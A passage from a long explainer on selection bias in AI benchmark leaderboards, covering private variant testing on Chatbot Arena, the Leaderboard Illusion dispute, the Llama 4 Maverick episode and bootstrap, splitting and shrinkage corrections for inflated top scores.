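Even with only the total scores, we can check whether a drop is too large to be luck. In the earlier example, 20 models average 75% on 500 public questions, with a correlation of 0.6 and true scores spread by 2 points. The winner leads the average by 4.4 points, of which 1.2 are luck, so on 500 private questions it should drop by about 1.2 points more than the average model. This extra drop has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so one of up to about 4 points would not be surprising. An extra drop of 7 points would need another explanation, such as contamination or tuning to the public test.

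This check works equally well for a model in the middle of the table. A model with an average score should have almost no extra drop due to luck, so if it falls 7 points more than its neighbors, selection can't be the reason. But if most of the models trained on the public questions, the average drop will include contamination too, which can be detected only from the older models' scores.

### What private questions leave in place

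A truly private test removes contamination but not selection luck, which can be large when a test has few questions. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so a score of 28% has a standard error of up to 3.9 points, and the test can't reliably separate DeepSeek from Kimi or Gemini 4 Argon. If ten equally good models took such a test and the noise in their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score would be about 4 points too high. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the noise from the models' answers but not from the choice of tasks. Private tests often have few questions because new expert-level tasks are expensive to write. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, and the set of physics questions taken from CritPt has only 40.

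Averaging several tests reduces the effect of luck on the index. The sizes and weights of eight of its tests imply a standard error of at most about 1.5 points. This estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, which uses a rating based partly on head-to-head comparisons. Luck could easily explain a one-point lead, but a 12-point gap is far too large.

Private questions also don't rule out adaptive overfitting. Artificial Analysis publishes each new model's score on every test, and developers can use those scores to decide what to change next, though they learn more slowly than from a public test they can run themselves. The questions may not stay private, either. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers, and the developer could keep them for training.

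## Private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, write their own prompts and add new votes every day, so there is no fixed set of questions for a model to memorize. The winner's curse can still inflate the scores, because a developer can test several unreleased variants on the site and then choose one to release. In 2025 a group of researchers and the site's operators publicly disagreed about the size of this effect. The blogger Willison (2025) noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

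### From votes to an Arena score

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. The site therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a score and predicts each vote from the difference between two scores:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

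The fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. A model that leads another by 10 points should win 51.4% of their battles. With a 50-point lead it should win 57%, and with a 100-point lead 64%. Two models can be compared even if they were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

After n votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At that level, each percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Arena points, which gives the formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion*:

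standard error ≈ 347 / √votes

This is 11.0 points after 1,000 votes, 7.8 after 2,000 and 6.3 after 3,000. These figures are slightly too low, because the formula assumes evenly matched opponents whose own scores are known exactly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new way of weighting the votes also widened the published intervals in July 2025.

### Twenty-seven private variants before Llama 4

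*The Leaderboard Illusion* combined about 2 million battles with leaderboard records for 243 models from 42 providers. These records covered only public models, because the operators removed private battles before releasing data. To find private models, the researchers wrote a script that took part in about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked both models who they were. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the scores.

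The script found 64 unreleased models that the researchers could trace to a developer and 14 that they could not. Meta had 27, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta's total was 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The developers could see each variant's score and make only their preferred one public.

The count relies on the models' answers about who made them. Most of the 27 models attributed to Meta gave its name many times, but two gave it only once. Such answers can be wrong. Several models built by the site's own team answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to identify their maker by other means. A model that another company adapted from Meta's Llama could also have given Meta as its maker. Still, the site's operators did not dispute the figure of 27 in their reply. The researchers note that their three-month study period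 coincided with Meta's preparations for releasing Llama 4, which makes other companies look less active by comparison.

They also suspected that private testing had started earlier. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Releasing two leading models within a week suggests that Google had several variants ready, but doesn't show how many it had tested on the site.

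Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized and had its own models on the leaderboard. The operators were defending their own site.

### What a simulated gain of 50 points consists of

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the benefit of private testing by simulating a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200 and recording the highest measured score. With 20 variants, the highest score was about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants, which can't be right if 20 variants gain 50. The larger figure appears to be left over from an earlier version of the simulation, so the 50-point figure is the one to use.

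The operators had criticized the earlier version in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve without fitting a Bradley-Terry model, that the chosen width of the curve determined the result, and that real differences between variants were mixed with noise. They ran their own simulation with identical variants, starting from real Arena data. In its reply to the paper, Arena put the resulting gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

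Under the expected-maximum formula, the best of 50 identical variants should score 2.25 standard errors too high, which is 14 points at 3,000 votes. The researchers' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case because it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. Ties could explain why the operators' result is lower than 14. If the fit counts a tie as half a win for each model, ties make the results less variable, and a tie rate of 40% would reduce the gain to 11 points. The researchers and the operators therefore nearly agree on how much luck alone raises the best variant's score.

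They disagree about the rest of the 50 points. The measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 variants to score 50 points above average. At 3,000 votes, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the spread must come from differences in true score that the researchers built into the simulation. Under the earlier rule for splitting a lead, about 3 of the 50 points are luck and 47 are ability, as voters judge it.

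The appendix counts all of this gain as bias, although only the part due to luck is inflation. The operators were right to separate luck from real differences between variants, but their example of 3,000 votes was favorable, since a private test may stop at 1,000. The table shows the expected results for 27 variants, using the appendix's example of a 20-point spread in true scores.

| Spread of the 27 variants' true scores | Votes per variant | Winner's lead over the average | Luck | Ability |
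|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical variants) | 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| None (identical variants) | 3,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 20 points | 1,000 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 20 points | 3,000 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also tested the effect on the site itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

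Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. A calculation supports this. Each interval extends about 21 points above and below the score. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, as the formula predicts for 1,000 votes. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 15 points, so two identical copies should differ by 12 points on average. A gap of 17 points or more would occur about a quarter of the time.

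The test therefore found nothing unusual, but it shows how easily noise can move a model past several others. The gap between the two scores also overstates the benefit of choosing the higher one. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains only half the gap, or about 6 points, because the true score lies, on average, midway between the two.

In a second test, the researchers submitted two variants of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference has a standard error of about 17 points, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the variants were equally good. They probably did differ, but the real difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. The paper calls the two scores the "extreme ends" of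 those obtained. If the researchers picked them from several scores, the evidence that the variants differ is weaker.

Taken at face value, a 38-point gap suggests that the true scores of such variants have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The simulation assumed a similar spread, so it may be more realistic than the operators' criticism implies. But this estimate comes from a single pair of models.

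### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

Arena argued that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" because new users keep voting. Votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant are indeed a fair test, just as new questions are on an ordinary benchmark. How quickly the displayed score improves depends on what the leaderboard does with the old votes. If it drops them, the inflation disappears immediately. If it gives old and new votes equal weight, the inflation shrinks more slowly:

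remaining inflation = initial inflation × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

When 27 identical variants get 1,000 votes each, the top-scoring variant's score is initially inflated by 22 points. The inflation falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to one point after about 21,000. If the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points, the initial inflation is 11 points and falls to less than 4 after 2,000 fresh votes.

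The best-scoring variant's confidence interval is misleading because it is centered on an inflated score. A single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high that its true score lies below its 95% interval. For the best of 27 identical variants, the chance is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%. Arena also uses these intervals to calculate the range of ranks a model could hold, so that range is misleading too.

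Dropping the old votes would make the score noisier for a while. After 2,000 fresh votes, its standard error would be 7.8 points, compared with 6.3 if the 1,000 old votes had also been unbiased. That seems a small increase in noise for removing 7 points of inflation, but the trade-off would be less attractive if the developer tested only two variants.

### Whether searching for a better variant is fair

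Arena defended private testing, saying, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." The researchers objected that some developers had far more opportunity than others to find their best model this way.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" illustrates the effect of private testing with a simulation of two providers. Provider B has the better family of models on average but submits only one of them. Provider A tests several variants, publishes the best and ends up ahead. With the numbers in the table above, A could start 30 points behind and still release the better model, because testing 27 variants yields a real gain of 35 to 38 points. The leaderboard would then usually rank the two released models correctly. But it would be wrong to conclude that A builds better models in general, since B may have had an even better variant that it never tested.

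The two sides disagreed about who could use private testing. The researchers found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large labs submit more models because they develop more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

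A small lab may run few private tests because it doesn't know about the option or because it has few variants to test, and the counts don't show which. But Chatbot Arena's operators promised to state explicitly in a future policy that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier text was not clear enough about this.

### Tuning a model to voters' taste

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it to give the kind of answers that voters prefer. Fresh votes will confirm a gain made this way, unlike one that came from luck. Private testing lets developers pick the best of several finished variants, and it also helps with this training because they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three.

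Old prompts are useful for training because many of them are submitted again. The researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases.

To measure the benefit, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then compared the copies with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

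| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 2 points, so chance can't explain the increase. If human voters had reacted as the judge did, the increase would equal about 200 Arena points, far more than any gain from luck. But Arena objected that a fixed test judged by a language model doesn't represent people's votes on the live site. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but the size of the benefit on the site remains unknown.

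Access to the data was uneven. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. Most of that disagreement was about definitions. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which have more restrictive licenses. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

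The researchers also reported that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. These figures are also subject to the winner's curse, because each is the highest daily rate of any of a provider's models. If a model's true rate were 10% and each day's sample contained 150 battles, its highest daily rate over 50 days would be about 15.5%. Random variation is far too small to produce 34%, but it exaggerates the contrast with a provider that had only one model in the sample, because a provider with many models has many more chances of an extreme reading.

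Voters' prompts also change over time, which can distort comparisons between current and retired models. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although the operators had officially retired only 47. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers retired one model just as the second kind of task became common. The retired model was weak on the first kind and strong on the second, so its score stayed too low, and the order of the other three also changed. More votes for the remaining models would not correct this distribution gap.

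### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of Maverick, a Llama 4 model, reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had optimized that version for conversation and released a different one for users to download.

The operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, promised to update their rules and added the downloadable version to the site. By April 12, that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

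Luck in selection can explain only a small part of this fall. Even if Meta had chosen the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants after 1,000 votes each, the expected inflation in its score would be 22 points. In the live test of Aya-Vision-32B, nine models fitted into a gap of 38 points. At that spacing across the upper part of the table, a fall of 30 places would mean a drop of more than 100 points. The leaders are usually further apart than models in the middle, so the true difference was probably larger.

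The main problem was that the score belonged to a different model from the one offered for download. Fresh votes for the experimental version might have confirmed its second place, and a statistical correction for the number of variants would have lowered its score only slightly. Buyers would still have needed a separate test of the downloadable version to know how well it performed.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer who does this can report good scores on every benchmark, even though no single model achieves them all.

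### How the rules have changed since 2025

Before the dispute, the site published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark such scores as "provisional" if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes.

The rule that followed was broader but less precise. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 8, 2025 labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release "preliminary", however many variants the developer tried. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy gives no number. The operators added the label to the leaderboard on September 18. The policy also allows all providers to test multiple variants, as far as the site's capacity permits.

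Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps these rules and adds others to address the Maverick problem. A developer can now have a model listed up to two weeks before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the released one. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

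Of the paper's five main proposals, the operators fully adopted only the one on listing retired models.

| Proposal in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted for unreleased models: results go privately to the developer, who may withdraw a model during the test. Tests of public models can't be stopped |
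| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: multiple variants allowed, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: no quotas |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with extra battles for new or leading ones |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

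The sampling rule had been closer to the proposal in September 2025, when a model was more likely to appear if its score was more uncertain, but also if its score was higher. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, defines public availability more strictly but leaves the rules on private variants and preliminary scores essentially the same. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies the site's announcements, lists no change to those rules between November 4 and December 3, 2026.

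Arena does not promise in its policies to drop old votes when it removes a preliminary label, but it can do so. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward, according to the changelog, which does not include a reason.

The rules also don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, so a reader who sees a preliminary score can't estimate its inflation and can only work out a plausible upper limit. For a score based on 1,000 private votes, the expected inflation would be 17 points if the developer had tested 10 identical variants and 25 points if it had tested 50.

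## Correcting the top score by resampling the test questions

A retest on new questions removes selection luck, but few benchmark owners have a second set of questions to spare. Anyone who has each model's result on each question can imitate a retest by resampling the questions already used.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The simplest correction is called sample splitting:

1. Divide the questions into two random halves before looking at any scores.
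2. Choose the model with the highest score on the first half.
3. Report that model's score on the second half.

The second half of the questions had no influence on which model was chosen, so the chosen model's score on that half is right on average, no matter how many models were compared or how similar their mistakes were.

Splitting the test makes the reported score less precise. In the earlier example of 20 models averaging 75% on 500 questions, only 250 questions now count toward the reported score, so its standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.7 points. Splitting helps only if it removes enough inflation to outweigh this loss of precision. If the models are equally good and their noise is independent, the winner's full-test score has a root-mean-square error of 3.8 points, nearly all of it inflation, so splitting gives a better estimate. If the true scores have a spread of 2 points and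 the noise has a correlation of 0.6, the full-test score has an error of only 2.2 points, inflation included, so splitting gives a worse estimate than no correction.

Choosing on half the questions also leads to more wrong choices. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for A/B tests and similar experiments and gives a formula for this loss. For two models whose true scores are 2 points apart, with independent noise, the chance of picking the worse one rises from 23% on 500 questions to 30% on 250. A developer can avoid the extra mistakes by releasing the model that wins on the full test, but the half-test score may then belong to a different model.

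Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two scores. It had almost no bias in the simulations by Berman and colleagues. But if the same model wins on both halves, the average is that model's full-test score, with no correction. All of the correction comes from cases where different models win, and the average then mixes the two models' scores. Cross-fitting is therefore accurate over many contests but awkward for a developer who has one score to report.

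Xu and colleagues describe a version of this correction that keeps the full-test winner. They take the winner's average drop over 200 random splits, divide it by √2 because half a test is noisier than a whole one, and subtract the result from the full-test score.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Their main method is a form of the bootstrap, a technique that draws new samples from the existing data as a substitute for collecting more. It needs a table with a row for each of the N questions and a column for each model:

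1. Draw m rows at random, with replacement, so that the same question can come up more than once.
2. Calculate every model's score on these m questions and rank the models again.
3. Take the winner of this resample and subtract its full-test score from its resample score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

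As a formula:

correction = √(m/N) × average of (resample winner's resample score − its full-test score)

Nobody knows the winner's true score in a real contest, but resampling treats the full test as the unlimited supply of questions. The full-test score of a resample's winner therefore counts as its true score, and its luck is its resample score minus its full-test score. A resample of m questions is noisier than the full test of N questions, so multiplying the luck by √(m/N) scales it down to the full test's noise level.

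Each draw takes a whole row, so all models are scored on the same questions in every resample. The method therefore accounts for shared mistakes without a separate estimate of the correlation, which the formula for equally good models needs.

The correction has to compare the winning model's score in each resample with that same model's score on the full test. Using the original leader's full-test score would estimate how far the top score exceeds the true score of the best model, which may not be the model that won. Berman and colleagues show that this gap differs from the gap between the top score and the winner's own true score by exactly the true score lost by picking the wrong model.

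The basic idea predates AI leaderboards. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) defined a selection bias for each place in a ranking and proposed subtracting it. Three of the four researchers behind the leaderboard method had also studied the problem for decisions such as A/B testing and pricing, in *The Winner’s Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*.

### Why each resample is smaller than the test

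The ordinary bootstrap draws as many questions as the test has (m = N). This fails when models are nearly tied. Suppose two equally good models happen to score 76% and 74%. The gap is due to chance, but the first model will still lead by two points on average across the resamples. It therefore wins too many of them, so the bootstrap understates how much chance affected which model came first, and the correction is too small.

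A longer test doesn't solve the problem, because accidental gaps between scores shrink at the same rate as resampling noise. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, illustrate this with five equally good candidates, one of which happened to score one standard error too high. Its average rank in repeated contests should be 3, but the ordinary bootstrap gives 1.95.

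Smaller resamples add noise while the accidental gap stays at two points, so the gap matters less. For equally good models, the earlier rule for splitting a lead shows how much this helps. Each model's resample score contains old luck from the full test and new luck from the resampling, and the new luck has N/m times the variance. The winner's lead divides between them in proportion to their variances. After multiplying by √(m/N), the correction recovers this share of the inflation on average:

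share recovered = 1 / √(1 + m/N)

In theory, the ordinary bootstrap removes 71% of the inflation in the top score. Drawing only 268 questions from the 500 raises that share to 81%, and drawing 41 raises it to 96%. When Xu and colleagues simulated two models half a point apart, the correction removed 82% of the inflation with 268 questions and 96% with 41, almost exactly as predicted.

Their theorem applies as the number of questions, N, grows. It assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source and that the models fall into tiers, with equal true scores within a tier and fixed gaps between tiers. The winner's score is then inflated by about δ/√N, where δ depends on the number of models in the top tier and how the noise in their scores is related. If m grows with N but m/N shrinks toward zero, the bias left after the correction shrinks faster than 1/√N.

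The default choice, m = N^0.9, meets this condition, but m/N falls very slowly as the test grows. It is 0.54 for a test of 500 questions and still 0.25 for a million, where the correction would recover 89% of the inflation among tied models. On tests of ordinary size, the theorem is a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee that the corrected score is unbiased.

### SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

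The main example uses the official SWE-bench Verified table of February 27, 2026, which listed 173 systems. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, below the best score of 80.9% that OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had reported four days earlier.

With 500 tasks, N^0.9 gives m = 268 and a factor of √(268/500) = 0.73. Across 5,000 resamples, the first-placed system scored about 1.53 points more than it did on the full test, and multiplying by 0.73 gives a correction of 1.12 points. The same calculation gives a correction of about 0.68 points for the second-placed system. Because the two leaders are tied, Xu and colleagues give both the average correction of 0.90 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

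Each place in the table has its own correction. The third-placed system's score falls by 0.60 points, from 78.8% to 78.2%. The leaders' advantage over it shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1 because their scores fall further. The same resamples also give a range of plausible ranks for each system.

The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.90 points. Those seven gains may still be real, because each new record replaced a score that was itself inflated, and much of the inflation cancels in the difference. The estimate is also based on the systems of February 2026, when the field may have been more crowded than in early 2025. But a gain of less than a point on this test is weak evidence of progress by itself.

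### Corrections on 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families, using tables dated between August 2024 and April 2026. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The table lists nine of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
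| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 3.9 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 3.1 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 0.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 0.5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
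| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 0.1 |

The two tests with only 50 questions have the largest corrections. The number of models matters less. The correction is half a point for AlpacaEval 2, which has 208 models, and three points for the airline test, which has seven.

The retail and telecom tests have the same number of questions and models, but the retail correction is about 12 times as large. The telecom leader was well ahead of the others and won 94% of the resamples, so there was little luck to remove. Scores near 100% also have less noise.

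### Checking the corrected scores

To check the method, Xu and colleagues reused their random splits of the 14 benchmarks. They corrected the winner's score using only the first half of the questions, then compared it with the same model's score on the second half. The correction reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

This average includes some large errors. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after the correction. On the airline test, it was 1.6 points too low, although random variation between splits could explain much of that. Splitting the same questions 200 times also provides weaker evidence than 200 new tests would, because every split shares the peculiarities of the original set.

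In a second check, the researchers generated 100 artificial leaderboards for which the true scores were known. They used a statistical model fitted to the SWE-bench Verified results, with an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task.

| Method | Average error in the winner's score | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
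| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| 200 repeated splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting removed nearly all of the bias, but its corrections varied more between leaderboards, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points compared with 0.29 for the m-out-of-N bootstrap, so its typical error was slightly larger. The three corrections had similar typical errors, and all three left less bias than a simple form of shrinkage.

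The best method reduced the typical error only from 1.97 points to 1.55. A correction estimates how lucky winners are on average but can't measure how lucky this particular winner was, so a corrected score of 78.3% still needs an error bar.

### Too much correction and the choice of m

When one model is clearly better than the rest, its score needs almost no correction, but the method still lowers it. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart on 500 questions, Xu and colleagues calculated a true inflation of only 0.008 points. The average correction was 0.18 points with 268 questions per resample and 0.82 points with 41. Small resamples are so noisy that the weaker model sometimes wins, so the method corrects as if the two models were closer than they are.

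The choice of m is therefore a trade-off between correcting too little when models are tied and correcting too much when one model is clearly ahead. The researchers measured this trade-off by simulating leaderboards of 2 to 100 models and trying different exponents in place of 0.9.

| True scores of the models | Most accurate exponents | Extra error at the default of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.1 to 0.7 | 8–18% with up to 10 models, 47–57% with 100 |
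| Spread over 2 standard errors | Almost anything from 0.4 to 0.9 | At most 8% |
| Spread over 15 standard errors | 0.7 to 1 | At most 5% |

The default exponent is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how far apart the true scores are, but it gave the smallest correction of any exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 on all 14 benchmarks. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the correction rises from 1.12 points at 0.9 to 1.91 at 0.4, and on SWE-bench Pro from 0.87 to 2.10. Xu and colleagues describe the corrections as stable across this range, but these differences are large for leaderboards that separate systems by tenths of a point. Anyone reporting a corrected score should state which m they used and give the result for at least one smaller value.

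Theory gives limited help in choosing m. Hall and Miller found that, for estimating ranks under certain conditions, the best m grows in proportion to √N, but the multiplier is hard to estimate. They also showed that smaller resamples can still fail when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise, because the models are then neither tied nor clearly separated. Many leaderboards have gaps of this size near the top.

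Berman and colleagues simulated comparisons of two treatments with 20 to 100 participants in total and found that none of the corrections was best in every case. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting removed the bias best, while bootstraps with small resamples tended to subtract too much. When the treatments were roughly two to four standard errors apart, the uncorrected score was best. For a leader that far ahead of second place, reporting the uncorrected score with its standard error is usually enough.

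The method also treats the questions as independent, although the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks come from only 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Xu and colleagues tried letting each project's tasks vary together. They also tried keeping each project's share of the tasks fixed in every resample, which raised the correction for first place only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.20 points.

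### Errors that every resample repeats

Resampling can't detect contamination. If a model has memorized some of the answers, its scores on the full test and on the resamples rise by the same amount on average, so the increase cancels when the method subtracts one score from the other.

On SWE-bench Verified, memorization may matter more than selection luck. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible, and that the model's reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of a later software release. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about seven times the 0.90-point correction for selection luck, although the model may not have memorized all of them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for at least some tasks.

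The company also reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of those tests rejected correct solutions. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Switching benchmarks doesn't remove selection luck, however, and the estimated inflation on SWE-bench Pro was about the same.

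The correction can miss adaptive overfitting entirely. In the earlier majority-vote attack, the final submission scored 60%, which was inflated by 10 points and far ahead of the 1,000 random guesses. If all 1,001 submissions appeared in one table, the majority vote would win almost every resample, so its average excess, and therefore the correction, would be close to zero.

The resampled contest includes only the models in the table, so the correction misses any selection among hidden variants. A developer who kept the question-by-question results of all its variants can fix this by adding them to the table as extra columns. Outsiders don't have those results, so their correction is likely to be too small.

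## Correcting the top score by shrinkage or by conditioning on the win

The bootstrap needs every model's result on every question, but many leaderboards publish only totals. Two older kinds of correction can work from scores and standard errors. Shrinkage pulls each score toward the group average, more strongly when the scores are noisy. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops conditioning, which works out which true scores are plausible for a model given that it beat the others. The two methods can disagree by several points because shrinkage depends on how the whole group scored, while conditioning depends mainly on how close the runner-up came.

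### Shrinking scores toward the average

Take the earlier table of 20 models that average 75%, with noise of 1.94 points and true scores spread by 2 points. Before looking at a model's score, the best guess of its true score is 75%, and the variance of that guess is 2² = 4. The measured score is a second estimate, with a variance of 1.94² = 3.75. If both follow bell curves, the best combination weights each estimate by one over its variance. Rearranging that weighted average gives:

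corrected score = average + share of real variance × (score − average)

share of real variance = real variance / (real variance + noise variance)

Here the share is 4 / 7.75, or 52%, so shrinkage lowers a winning score of 80.2% to 75 + 0.52 × 5.2, or about 77.7%. It raises a score of 71% to 72.9%. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 95% interval for the winner runs from about 75.0% to 80.4%.

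When all models have the same standard error, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. On Chatbot Arena it could change the order, because models with fewer votes have larger standard errors and so shrink more. Suppose true Arena scores average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model at 1250 after 1,000 votes shrinks to about 1238, while one at 1245 after 10,000 votes shrinks only to about 1244 and moves ahead.

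Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the published scores in a table gives an estimate of the real variance, here 7.75 − 3.75 = 4. The estimate is rough for a short table. With 20 models, the variance of the published scores has a standard error of about a third of its value, and changing the variance by up to that much in either direction puts the winner's corrected score anywhere from 76.5% to 78.3%.

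If the noise has a correlation of 0.6 across models, each model's own noise variance is only 1.5. The same published scores then imply a real variance of 6.25, and the winner's score shrinks only to 79.2%. Shrinkage does not remove the luck that the models share. If the questions happened to suit every model, the average is too high, and so are all the corrected scores.

### Tweedie's formula

True scores need not follow a bell curve. A leaderboard may have a long tail of weak models, or a few that are far ahead. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied a correction that drops this assumption, though it still requires bell-curve noise:

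corrected score = score + noise variance × slope of the log density at that score

The density is the smoothed histogram of all measured scores. The formula comes from writing the density as the noise curve averaged over all possible true scores, then differentiating. Differentiating each noise curve multiplies it by (true score − measured score) / noise variance. The slope of the log density is therefore the expected gap between true and measured score, divided by the noise variance.

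The histogram falls near the top of a table, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. Where the fall is steep, many more models score just below a given value than just above it, so a model measured at that value more likely has a true score below it than above it. If the measured scores follow a bell curve, the slope at 80.2% is −5.2 / 7.75 = −0.67 per point, and the formula gives 80.2 − 3.75 × 0.67 = 77.7%, the same as before.

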